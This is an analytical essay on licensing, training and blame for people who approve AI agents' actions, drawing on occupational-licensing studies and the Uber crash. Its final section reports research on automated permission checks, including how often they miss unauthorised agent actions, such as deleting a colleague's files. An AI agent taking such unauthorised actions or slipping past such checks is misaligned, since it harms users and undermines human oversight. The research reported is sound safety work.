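*Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (Barrios, 2021) describes the same argument for licensing accountants. Investors rely on figures checked by accountants they did not choose and have no authority over.

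A company's clients also can't tell careful approvers from careless ones, so they won't pay more for careful ones, and the company has less reason to train anyone. A licence can help by making every approver train. A voluntary certificate can also help, because clients can ask to see it. The argument for a compulsory licence is stronger when the people at risk are not clients and can't ask to see a certificate.

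A licence can also make matters worse. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) explain in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* that licensing may raise the price of a service and push people towards cheaper, inferior substitutes. With AI agents, the substitute is to let the agent run without asking. A company short of licensed approvers can do this by changing one setting, as many Claude Code users already do. A law that licensed only the people who answer approval prompts would give companies a reason to remove the prompts, so it would also have to specify which actions need a person's approval.

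### The "AI driver's licence"

*The AI Driver's Licence*, a proposal that Joshua W posted on the forum LessWrong, would require a licence for anyone who uses an advanced AI system. Applicants would take an online course on safety and ethics and pass an online exam, spending five to twelve hours in total. An international body such as ISO, which publishes technical standards, would set the requirements. Independent organisations would issue the licences, and governments would audit them. Companies that offer the systems would have to check that their users had a licence.

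The AI licence would have little in common with a driving licence. According to the proposal, a British driving licence takes three to six months and about $2,000 to get, and requires a practical exam. The AI licence is much closer to another of the proposal's examples, a five-hour online course in research ethics that some universities require before they share patient data.

The proposal aims mainly to prevent deliberate misuse and accidents within organisations. An ethics course might deter some misuse, but it would not help a well-meaning approver notice that a command targets the wrong database. The proposal also provisionally covers only systems in the EU AI Act's high-risk category, which leaves out most coding agents. The licence would normally be permanent, although the proposal notes that new models might justify an expiry date.

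Another problem is that independent issuers would compete to make their exams easier unless the auditors checked what licence holders could do, because an easy exam is the most convenient one for someone who only wants permission to use an AI system. The proposal predicts that "the most convenient and cheap licences will be most successful", but it counts this as an advantage of having independent issuers.

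One reader replied that every licence ultimately rests on the threat of force, and that this is reason enough to oppose the idea. The same objection applies to driving licences, so it will persuade few people who accept those. The reader also predicted that committees and pressure groups would fill the licence with arbitrary rules, and that it would block competition more than it improved safety. This objection is more serious because we can compare it with what happened in other occupations.

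Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, raises a similar concern about licensing AI developers in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). The commission issues more than three million licences to use the airwaves, and in Wheeler's experience they came to protect the businesses that held them more than they protected the public. Unlicensed broadcasters were also hard to stop, and one ran a pirate station from a Brooklyn attic with a laptop and an ordinary transmitter.

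Wheeler points out that people can run free AI models just as easily without permission. Enforcement would be even harder for approvers, because someone who runs an open-source agent at home has no supplier to check their licence. Wheeler prefers standards for the effects of AI that apply to everyone, licensed or not. For approvers, that could mean checking how many planted harmful requests a company lets through, whoever its approvers are.

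### Could a licence help an approver say no?

An approver may find it hard to refuse a deletion request when their manager wants the queue cleared. A licensed approver could tell the manager that approving the request without reading it would break a professional code and might end the approver's career.

US accountants work under a code of this kind. They can lose their licence for fraud or "discreditable acts", among other things (Sutherland, Uckert and Vetter, 2024, *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor Markets*). Only licensed accountants may issue opinions on audited accounts, so an employer can't hand the job to a more obliging colleague who has no licence. A voluntary certificate would not give an approver that protection, so this is one of the few arguments for a licence in particular.

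There is little evidence that licensing would work for approvers. Cigna's doctors were licensed and still signed claim denials in batches. A licence gives someone a reason to refuse only if a professional code specifies when they must refuse and the regulator enforces it. Sutherland and colleagues found a disciplinary record for about 0.5% of accountants, which could mean that accountants behave well or that regulators rarely act.

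A specialised qualification can weaken an employee's position. Chicago Booth's *Have we been overtraining accountants* describes a March 2026 working paper by Anthony Le and Parth Shah, which found that accountants who had to take more accounting-specific courses earned less than those with fewer such requirements and were much less likely to move to jobs outside the field. Le and Shah argue that skills people can't use elsewhere shift bargaining power to employers. A certificate that covered only one AI agent would likewise be less useful in another job, so an approver who held one might be less willing to risk their current job by refusing to approve an action.

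A licence could also make approvers refuse too often. If they could lose it for approving a harmful action but faced no penalty for needless refusals, their safest choice would be to refuse anything doubtful. A law that protected approvers from punishment for refusing in good faith would give them some of the same standing to refuse as a licence, without requiring an exam.

### What licensing does to pay and employment

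Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, studied occupations that some states license and others don't. Minnesota licenses dental assistants, for example, while Wisconsin does not. Using national survey data, they estimated what happens when an occupation in a state goes from entirely unlicensed to entirely licensed:

- Wages rise by 15%.
- Hours per worker rise by 3%.
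- Employment falls by 29%.

Customers valued licensed work more, but only enough to offset about 80% of the higher price. Higher wages made up for about 60% of what the extra training cost workers. Licensing reduced the total value that workers and customers gained from the occupation by about 12%, and workers bore 70% of the loss.

Suppose a licence reduced the number of approvers by the same 29% while the number of prompts stayed the same. Each remaining approver would have to read 141 prompts a day instead of 100, and approval fatigue would cancel some of the benefit of better training. The real effect could be much smaller, because approving is usually a small part of another job and employers might pay for existing staff to qualify.

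Clement (2020) points out in *The (negative) value of a job license* that the 12% estimate gives little information about doctors and lawyers, whom every state licenses, or about waiters, whom no state licenses. Kleiner and Soltas also assume that a licensed worker's mistakes do not hurt third parties, though they acknowledge that such harm could justify a licence, for instance when careless building work endangers passers-by. Their estimate therefore leaves out harm to third parties, which is the best reason to license approvers.

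Evidence on whether licensing improves quality is mixed. Anderson and colleagues describe a study which found that US Air Force recruits from states with the strictest rules for dentists had no healthier teeth than other recruits, although there was evidence that the rules raised prices. Another study they cite found that regulating child care led to fewer centres but better care.

### Midwives and basic instruction

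In the early twentieth century, most American women gave birth at home with a doctor or a midwife, and many states let anyone work as a midwife. States began requiring midwives to have licences at different times, so Anderson and colleagues could compare how death rates changed after each law with how they changed in states without a new law. Licensing reduced deaths from pregnancy and childbirth by 7–8%. Midwives attended only about 40% of births before the First World War, so deaths among their own patients may have fallen by about 18%.

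Deaths from tetanus and from infections unrelated to childbirth did not fall when the laws came in, which suggests that a general improvement in hygiene did not produce the pattern. The effect also seems to have been stronger in cities, where officials enforced the laws more strictly.

Some states required midwives to graduate from a recognised school, while others licensed them after basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer. Even the lighter rules reduced deaths by about 5%. The estimated benefit was larger where midwives had to graduate, but the difference could be due to chance.

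Basic instruction probably worked because it covered a few very important things. Midwives learned to keep clean, avoid unnecessary intervention and recognise when they needed a doctor. Approvers might similarly learn to check which database a command will reach, count the records it affects and call a specialist if the number looks wrong. These habits are easy to teach, but the evidence for them is far weaker than the evidence for clean hands in childbirth.

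Deaths were also common enough to measure, at roughly one in 150 births. If only one approval request in 10,000 is harmful, a regulator would need to plant harmful requests to find out whether a similar rule for approvers was working.

### Accountants and the extra year

US accountants once needed 120 credit hours of university study, which usually took four years. Florida raised the requirement to 150 hours in 1983, in effect adding a fifth year, and by 2015 every other state had followed. Supporters expected better training and stronger candidates.

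Barrios found that the rule reduced the number of people taking the licensing exam for the first time by 15%. It deterred some strong candidates who would have passed all four parts at one sitting. Barrios also examined the online CVs of more than 23,000 accountants and found that those who had done the extra year were promoted no faster than the others and stayed no longer with their firms.

Sutherland and colleagues found that the number of new Black and Hispanic accountants fell by 26%, compared with 14% for white and Asian accountants. The falls were concentrated in states that offered students the least financial aid, which suggests that many people could not afford another year of study. Accountants who qualified under the new rule were no less likely to face discipline for misconduct.

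Promotions and disciplinary records are indirect measures of an accountant's work, so these studies could have missed a modest benefit, though probably not a large one. The extra courses may have had no benefit because accountants already had to pass a demanding exam, and most states did not require the courses to be about accounting. The midwifery laws, by contrast, often required specific instruction where none had been required before.

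States are now undoing the rule. According to CFO Brew's *RIP 150-hour rule*, 38 have changed their requirements since 2025. In Kansas, for example, candidates can now qualify with a four-year degree, two years of work experience and the exam. *States overhaul 150-hour rule* (Hagy, 2026) reported in June that only a few states had yet to act. The requirement had lasted more than 40 years in Florida, which suggests that a bad licensing rule can take a long time to correct.

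### Who gains from a requirement

On the available evidence, the extra year was credentialism, because it required more study without measurably improving the work. Such rules can last because the burden falls on people who have not yet joined the profession, while its members and the universities have organisations to represent them. When the accountants' national association voted on the extra year in 1988, 84% of voting members supported the requirement, which would apply only to new members.

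Universities also had an interest in the wording. Barrios reports that Oklahoma's original bill required graduate courses, which many four-year universities could not offer. The bill failed after these universities lobbied against it, then passed after legislators changed it to allow other advanced courses. The change made the rule easier to meet but weakened the connection between the extra study and an accountant's work.

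A licence for approvers would create similar interests. *The AI Driver's Licence* lists the new business of training and testing people as an advantage. But a training company earns the same fee whether or not its students catch more harmful actions. It would profit from longer courses and more frequent renewals, and its staff would probably be among the few people with time to attend the committee that sets the requirements.

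A requirement can be useful even if its supporters stand to gain from it. The midwifery laws saved lives, although the doctors who campaigned for them competed with midwives for patients. The doctors blamed midwives for fatal infections, even though studies at the time found that mothers attended by doctors died at higher rates than those attended by trained midwives. A regulator should therefore ask anyone who proposes a course for catch rates and false alarm rates, whatever their motives.

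Commercial AI certificates already exist. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, offers one for people who work in AI governance, and Stanford University's engineering school offers a graduate certificate in AI. *The AI Driver’s Licence* observes that such certificates seem mostly to help people earn more, and that nobody needs one to use AI. The paper mentions no evidence that they measure the ability to catch a harmful action. Knowing AI law or how models work could help someone write a company's rules for agents, but noticing that a deletion matches too many records takes a different skill.

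An employer considering a certificate should ask the issuer whether candidates had to sort harmful requests from harmless ones, and what share of each kind they got right. If the issuer can't answer, the employer can run its own test by planting one harmful request for each of 45 certificate holders and 45 colleagues who do similar work. That would usually be enough to detect a difference as large as that between rates of 40% and 14%. The test would not prove that the course caused the difference, but that may not matter to an employer who only wants to choose good approvers.

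### A break-even calculation

Training pays for itself when the harm it prevents costs more than the training. The average harm at which the two are equal is:

Break-even harm = annual cost ÷ (requests per year × share that are harmful × rise in catch rate)

If an approver handles 20,000 requests a year and 1 in 10,000 is harmful, the approver sees two harmful requests a year. Training raises the catch rate from 14% to 40%, so it prevents 0.52 harmful actions a year (2 × 0.26). If the training costs $2,000 a year, it pays for itself when the average harmful action would do more than about $3,850 of damage.

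All of these inputs are assumptions, and changing them changes the answer a lot. The 14% is close to what Anthropic measured among its testers, but the 40% is a hopeful guess, because the evidence that training raises catch rates comes mostly from short laboratory experiments.

| Case | What changes from the starting example | Harmful actions prevented per year | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|---|
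| Starting example | Nothing | 0.52 | $3,850 |
| Occasional user | 1,000 requests a year | 0.026 | $77,000 |
| Rarer harm | 1 request in 100,000 is harmful | 0.052 | $38,500 |
| Weak course | Catch rate rises only to 19% | 0.10 | $20,000 |
| Expensive licence | Costs $10,000 a year | 0.52 | $19,200 |
| Screened requests | 2,000 requests a year, 1 in 200 harmful | 2.6 | $770 |

The last row describes an approver who sees only requests that an automated check has flagged as risky. They read a tenth as many requests as the approver in the starting example, but five times as many of them are harmful. Training is most valuable for these approvers if it works as well on these harder cases, which is uncertain.

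The $2,000 also excludes costs that arise after the course. Suppose trained approvers spend five more seconds on each request. Over 20,000 requests, that takes about 28 hours, or roughly $1,700 at $60 an hour. If their false alarm rate also rises from 3% to 5%, they will refuse about 400 more harmless requests a year, which adds $2,000 at $5 of lost time each. The full cost is then about $5,700, and the break-even harm rises to about $10,900. An employer who counts only the course fee could wrongly conclude that training is worth the money.

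Average harm is hard to estimate because most of it may come from a few disasters. If 99 harmful actions in 100 cost $500 each and the other cost $1 million, the average would be about $10,500, well above the break-even point in the starting example. If each approver received two harmful requests a year, a company with one approver would face a potential disaster about once in 50 years, while a company with 100 approvers would face about two a year. The smaller company may reasonably but wrongly conclude from its own experience that training is a waste of money.

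### When the law should step in

The same calculation shows when an employer will train approvers without a law. Suppose the average harmful action does $6,000 of damage, $2,000 to the company and $4,000 to its customers. In the starting example, training would prevent about $3,100 of harm a year at a cost of $2,000, so it is worth having. But the company would save only about $1,000, so it won't pay for the training unless something forces it to. If the company bore $5,000 of the damage, training would save it $2,600 a year. It would then have a financial reason to train approvers anyway, and a law would mostly add paperwork.

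A training requirement makes most sense for people who approve many risky actions that could seriously harm outsiders, such as payments from clients' accounts or changes to patients' records. It makes much less sense for a developer whose agent can damage only the developer's own files. Suppose this developer answers 1,000 requests a year, one request in 10,000 is harmful, and the developer's time is worth $60 an hour. If a five-hour course raised the developer's catch rate by five percentage points for a year, the average harmful action would have to cost $60,000 for the course to pay for itself. For a twelve-hour course, the figure would be $144,000. A licence required of everyone who approves agents' actions would cover many people like this developer.

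A licence also has to improve on the employer's own training, which is harder than improving on no training. Suppose the licence costs $10,000 a year, including the higher wages that licensed staff can demand, while employer training costs $2,000 and produces a 40% catch rate. If there are two harmful actions a year to catch and the average harm is $50,000, the licence must prevent 0.16 more of them a year to justify the extra $8,000, which requires a catch rate of 48%. If the average harm is $10,000, the required catch rate is 80%. A licence based on a few hours of online study is very unlikely to produce an improvement that large. The higher wages are a gain for the licensed staff, so the licence could be worth slightly more to society than to the employer.

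## Who is to blame for a bad approval, and would a certificate change that?

When an agent's approved action causes harm, the approver is easy to blame because the log shows who approved it. It is harder to see who decided how many prompts the approver would get, what each one would show, and whether there would be a backup. A certificate could protect approvers from unfair blame or expose them to more of it, depending largely on whether it places any duties on the employer.

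### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, a person who had limited control over it can take the blame. She compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person protects the system, and this can happen without anyone intending it.

Early headlines blamed human error for the accident at Three Mile Island, but the licensed operators had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level in the reactor core. They had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full and misled them. An approver who sees only an agent's own description of a deletion has a similar problem.

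Certificates do not necessarily keep blame from falling on the human operator. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) quotes Elish on the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. Elish traced the main causes to the interaction between the crew and the automation, which no certification covered. The autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way that its certification recognised, so only the pilots were left to blame. A company could likewise have a tested agent and a certified approver without checking whether a person can judge that agent's prompts as fast as they arrive.

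### The Uber test car

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed.

Few approvers will get as much training as this driver had. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, describes the training in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The course lasted three weeks and included practice on a closed track with motorised dummies as pedestrians. Trainees had to pass a written test and a driving test before going out on public roads with a mentor. The driver had since completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself, and had received an award for good performance.

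The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The driver was looking down, as she had done 23 times in the previous three minutes, and looked up about one second before impact. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It ruled out the driver's licensing, experience and knowledge of the system as factors.

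Investigators also found serious faults at Uber:

- The system could not predict that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its drivers for exactly that.
- When the system recognised an emergency, it held back from braking for one second, partly to give the driver time to take over.
- Uber had switched off the car's original emergency brakes while its own system was driving. In simulations by Volvo, which made the car, those brakes avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.
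- About five months earlier, Uber had stopped sending a second employee in each car.
- Cameras faced the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, even though Uber had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rule in under a year.

The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. The NTSB does not assign legal blame.

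Prosecutors pursued only the driver. Fortune (2019) reported that a county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber in March 2019 and asked the police to investigate the driver further. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that the attorney's office gave no reasons. The law journal article *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* recounts that prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide in September 2020, after Uber had settled with Herzberg's family.

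The backup driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers said she was looking at work messages on a company phone while a show played on her own phone. One of them argued that once Uber put her in the car alone, a crash was not a matter of "if but when". The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only".

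The driver is not a pure example of a moral crumple zone, because she could brake and would have had two to four seconds to react if she had been watching. But the NTSB also found that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. Uber relied on a lone driver to do this and removed other protections, including automatic braking. Punishing her might make other drivers more careful, but it would not restore those protections.

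### Two things a certificate could do

A certificate could help by defining reasonable care in advance. Suppose its standard requires an approver to confirm which database a deletion will reach, compare the number of matching records with an independent figure, and refuse approval if either check is impossible. An approver who made both checks and still allowed a bad deletion could show they had met the standard. If a manager told them to skip the checks, they could cite the standard when refusing.

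Without a standard, people will tend to judge approvers by outcomes, and would eventually blame almost all of them. An approver who sees two harmful requests a year and catches 80% of them has an 89% chance of missing at least one within five years. For an approver who catches only 50%, the chance is 99.9%. Having made at least one bad approval in five years therefore does little to distinguish a good approver from a mediocre one.

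But an employer could also use the certificate to show that it had met its obligations, and leave the approver to explain the failure. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, points out that outsiders can see whether an organisation assigned and trained someone to oversee a system, but not whether that person could catch a mistake. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports a warning from Fink, who analysed Article 14 of the EU AI Act, that the overseer may become a "liability sponge" for failures they cannot realistically prevent. Fink also sees a risk that more intense human oversight will come with weaker safeguards elsewhere. For example, a company might stop paying for backups because it has certified approvers.

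The wording of the certificate could make the better outcome more likely. If it lists only what the approver must know, only the approver can fail to meet it. But it could also be valid only while the employer meets certain conditions, such as showing the target database in each prompt and limiting the number of requests per hour. An employer that broke those conditions could no longer rely on the certificate, and the approver would have a defence.

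### A negligence standard aimed at the companies

Htin, whose proposals on training for failure came up earlier, wants courts to look harder at the companies behind an AI system. Htin starts from the Learned Hand formula, a test that US courts use for negligence. Someone is negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

Under the Hand formula, failing to take a precaution is negligent if B < PL, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. Suppose showing the number of matching records in every prompt would cost a company $5,000 a year and reduce the yearly chance of a $1 million loss from 3% to 1%. The expected saving is $20,000, so the company would be negligent if it left the number out. If the approver had to count the records manually for 20,000 requests, at two minutes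 each and $60 an hour, it would cost $40,000. That is more than the expected saving, so the approver would not be negligent for failing to count every time.

Htin argues that the formula gives courts little guidance on AI, because nobody has defined how much effort oversight should take. Courts may then reason backwards from the accident and conclude that someone must have been careless. Htin would replace this with three duties:

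1. The organisation using the system must design the overseer's job around what people can actually do, and train them for the system's failures. A judge might have to write down their reasoning before seeing a computer's risk score, for example.
2. If an AI system causes harm that nobody can explain, courts should presume that its developer was negligent unless the developer can show that it followed a recognised risk-management process.
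3. Both companies must monitor the system after release and report serious failures and near misses to a central database. Once a failure appears there, companies could no longer call it unforeseeable.

These duties fall on the companies, and Htin proposes no separate duty for the individual overseer. That is a sensible correction if Htin is right that a law requiring what people cannot reliably do in effect requires them to break it.

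Under the second duty, though, a developer whose prompts were useless could still defend itself by producing the right documents, much as an employer could produce a certificate. Courts would need to ask whether the process had improved the prompts. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive already contains a related presumption for cases where technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove how a product caused harm.

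### Not looking, and looking but deferring

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes two ways of wrongly following a machine. In weak automation bias, a person doesn't look at contrary evidence that is readily available. In strong automation bias, the person knows about the evidence and follows the machine anyway.

An approver who never opens the list of matching records shows the weak kind. An approver who sees 4,000 matches at a company that has only ever had 600 trial accounts, and still approves the deletion, shows the strong kind. Jovchevski and colleagues associate the weak kind with negligence, and they object to the strong kind because the person has handed over a judgement they had a duty to make.

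Both labels apply only when the person had evidence they could have used. Jovchevski and colleagues add that a mistake caused by an unreasonable workload may not be automation bias. The Uber driver fits the weak kind fairly well, because she could have seen Herzberg by looking at the road. Uber had given her more to do by removing the second employee. But she did not touch the car's tablet in the 19 minutes before the crash, so the extra work does not explain why she was looking down.

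Training plausibly makes the weak kind more blameworthy, because a trained approver can't say they didn't know they should check the list. But knowing that attention fades does not stop it from fading. It may be fairer to criticize an earlier decision by the approver, such as carrying on for a third hour after noticing that they had stopped reading. They can reasonably be blamed for that if they were free to take a break.

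For the strong kind, training matters most when it teaches approvers what the evidence means. Without it, an approver might assume the agent has a good reason for matching 4,000 records, when training should have taught them that this is a warning sign.

Even so, the trained approver may be right to think the agent is probably correct. Suppose one request in 2,000 is harmful, and a suspicious record count appears in 60% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. A request with a suspicious count then has only about a 3% chance of being harmful. If a wrong deletion would be a disaster, 3% is far too high to approve without another check. The approver would be wrong to ignore the stakes, and a course should explicitly teach approvers to consider them.

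Logs may not show which kind of bias occurred. In the spacecraft experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, some students called up all the readings they needed but apparently did not take them in. A court that saw only the clicks might conclude that they had knowingly ignored the evidence. A certificate could make the court more inclined to think so, because it would expect a certified person to understand what was on the screen.

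### How large a company's promise must be

A company could also promise to pay if its human oversight fails. Bauer models how large a payment courts must be willing to enforce for clients to learn anything from such a promise. In the model, oversight suffers when the enforceable payment is too small. These payments are damages the company agrees to in a contract, not fines on approvers.

Suppose a firm sells an AI-produced audit for $100,000 and claims that its staff can catch the AI's mistakes. The client can't tell from the audit whether this is true. A promise to pay for failures helps if it is large enough that only a firm with capable staff would make it. In the model, the payment must be at least:

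Value of the contract ÷ (θ₀ × (1 − ξκ))

Here θ₀ is the baseline chance that the client can prove a failure. The term ξκ reduces that chance when the checker and the producer rely on the same AI model, because they may make the same mistakes. If θ₀ is 0.85 and ξκ is 0.4, the client can prove about 51% of failures, so the payment must be about $196,000. If a court enforced only the actual loss of $100,000, the promise would be too small to be informative.

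Bauer makes three main assumptions:

- Firms promise the largest sum that the law might allow. Courts enforce it in full if they accept that keeping capable people available is a legitimate interest, and otherwise enforce only the actual loss.
- Courts accept that interest only where such promises really would distinguish firms with capable staff from firms without them.
- Cases differ in how easily a client can prove a failure, but proof is never certain.

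If everyone expects courts to enforce only actual losses, courts learn nothing from the promises, see no interest to protect, and so enforce only actual losses. In Bauer's example for England, the legal maximum is four times the loss. The multiple gradually falls to one if people expect courts to enforce less than about 1.77 times the loss, and rises to four if they expect more. A long withdrawal of insurance could push the market into the lower outcome, and restoring the insurance would not by itself reverse this.

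Bauer proved part of the argument in the proof checker Lean, but that does not show that courts behave as the model assumes. The second assumption is especially demanding because a judge would have to know whether a whole class of promises works. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, knows of no court that has recognised this interest. Bauer also chose the model's numbers to fit legal sources without estimating them statistically, and other plausible values put the 1.77 threshold anywhere between about 1.6 and 2.2.

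The model still gives a reason to be wary of certificates. Where courts award damages only for actual losses, as Bauer believes they do in the United States, clients would learn little from a firm's promise to pay. They might rely instead on its staff's certificates, which cost the firm nothing extra when oversight fails.

### When blame is fair

Blaming an approver is fair only if they had a real chance to decide differently. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that accountable people need freedom to decide as well as a reason to fear punishment. People in a moral crumple zone fear punishment but lack that freedom. A personal qualification should therefore come with four things the employer controls.

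| Condition | What the employer should provide | Sign that it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough minutes to check a risky request | A target that allows only seconds for each one |
| Information | Facts from outside the agent, such as the target database and record count | A prompt with only the agent's description |
| Authority | The right to refuse or pause without being penalised | Refusals that count against the approver's performance |
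| Manageable workload | Limits on requests and hours, with breaks | A queue that nobody could read properly |

The EU AI Act will require authority and support for overseers of high-risk systems, but an employer can provide all four without waiting for a law. Time is the easiest to calculate. Suppose an approver gets 100 requests a day, ten of them risky. At 30 seconds for an ordinary request and five minutes for a risky one, the work takes 95 minutes. If the employer allows only 20, it can't fairly blame the approver for skipping checks. Cigna's licensed doctors, who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, had a more extreme version of the same problem.

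Work can also be too monotonous. Uber had let its drivers work for up to ten hours. After the crash, it limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. It also brought back the second employee and installed cameras that sound a chime when a driver looks away for several seconds.

The employer also has to check that approvers are still paying attention. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of cases where a person agreed with the machine, and requiring a written reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. Written reasons would make sense for the ten risky requests, but requiring them for all 100 would use up the time approvers need for checking.

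If an employer does all this and a trained approver still skips a check, the approver deserves a substantial share of the blame. Someone like Grigorev, who runs an agent on a personal project, sets their own pace and can refuse anything, so they bear more of the responsibility. The agent's maker is still partly responsible if the screen did not show what the command would destroy.

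## Would better tools or fewer approvals work better than training?

An employer could change approvers' jobs instead of training them. Automated checks already handle most routine requests, and do so better than people clicking through prompts. But the remaining requests tend to be difficult, so a company with good checks may need fewer but more skilled approvers.

### How an automated check sorts actions

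Anthropic explains that Claude Code's check sorts actions into three groups. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review them later with version control, which keeps earlier copies. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a separate AI model that decides whether to allow them in the user's place.

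That model works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, it would have wrongly blocked about 8.5% of harmless ones. The second stage reasons through only the actions that the first one flagged, which reduces the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4%. But it also lets through more unauthorised actions. In Anthropic's test of 52 unauthorised actions, the two stages together missed 17%, while the first alone would have missed 6.6%. With so few examples, the true miss rate for the two stages together could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%.

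The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they couldn't lead the model to a bad decision. Human approvers, by contrast, usually see the agent's description at the top of the prompt. An employer could try showing them the command and the affected records first, and the explanation only on request.

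When the automated check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route. After repeated blocks, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops the agent if it is running unattended. Anthropic also lets organisations require a person's approval for particular actions, such as sending code to a shared project. A few actions, including deleting critical folders, always need a person's approval, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that in recent versions, interactive sessions on every plan start with the automated check turned on.

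OpenAI has built a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions from inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent needs no permission. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for the other 720. The reviewer allowed 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, so a person had to deal with only three requests.

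The case against relying on people for routine work is strong, especially since Claude Code's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment where testers refused 13.6%. But Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, because an automated check reduces risk without eliminating it. Missing about one overstep in six may be tolerable on a test server, but a single mistake on a customer database could cost more than years of careful review.

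The advice to switch to manual approval makes sense only if the person reviews carefully. Someone who clicks through the prompts would probably be less safe than if they had kept the check.

### Limits that nobody wrote down

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code's check independently in *Measuring the Permission Gate* and found that it missed 81% of unauthorised actions. The test used AmPermBench, a set of 128 software-operations tasks with requests that are deliberately vague about how far the user's permission extends. The company's 17% comes from real actions that employees had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to these different kinds of work and don't think the two results contradict each other.

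A November follow-up shows how much the vagueness matters. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on Claude Code, Codex and a third agent, Qwen Code. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files but doesn't say whose. The benchmark's answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the check approves the agent's proposal to delete a colleague's.

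The three checks approved between 54% and 93% of the unauthorised actions. But 132 of the 143 actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the agent's tool outputs. Stronger AI models did not reliably fix this.

Yang and colleagues then stated the limits in each request, such as whose files the agent could delete. On the same recorded actions, miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checks blocked fewer legitimate actions. In 384 new runs with the limits stated, the agents proposed no unauthorised actions, and Claude Code left the system in the correct state in 94% of tasks, up from 25%.

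Real users would probably do less well, because the researchers took their statements from the answer key and did not test incomplete or mistaken ones. Still, the result suggests a use for training beyond approval prompts. People who give agents work could learn to specify which database and whose records the agent may touch, and what it must leave alone. Teaching this would take much less time than teaching them to recognise every kind of bad command, but Yang and colleagues did not test whether a course would improve people's requests.

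It also gives a person one advantage over the check. Whoever asked for the clean-up knows whose files they meant, even if they forgot to write it down. An approver in another department doesn't know this and may do no better than the check.

### Clearer screens

Approvers might catch more mistakes if the software presented an agent's work better. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested this in three studies of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. They mostly judged an agent's answers and approved few individual actions, but like approvers, they had to find a small mistake in a long record.

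The first study used the agent's existing display, which lists every step with summaries. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed the estimate, and none of those three got the right answer.

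For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter summaries by hand.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Text with links to the evidence | 52% | 83% |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

Participants did different tasks with each design, so some of the difference may reflect how hard the tasks were. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this mistake by showing a sensible sequence of steps while hiding how badly the agent carried out one of them.

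The third study combined the list of requirements and assumptions with links to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong. When participants caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 seconds with the ordinary one.

Participants judged 77.1% of answers correctly with the new interface and 72.9% with the old one, a difference of only two answers out of 48. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers.

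People who missed an error were also more confident with the new interface, rating their certainty at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 without it. Each average covers only 11 judgements, so the size of the increase is very uncertain. Still, the result suggests that asking staff whether a new approval screen makes them feel more certain is a poor way to choose one.

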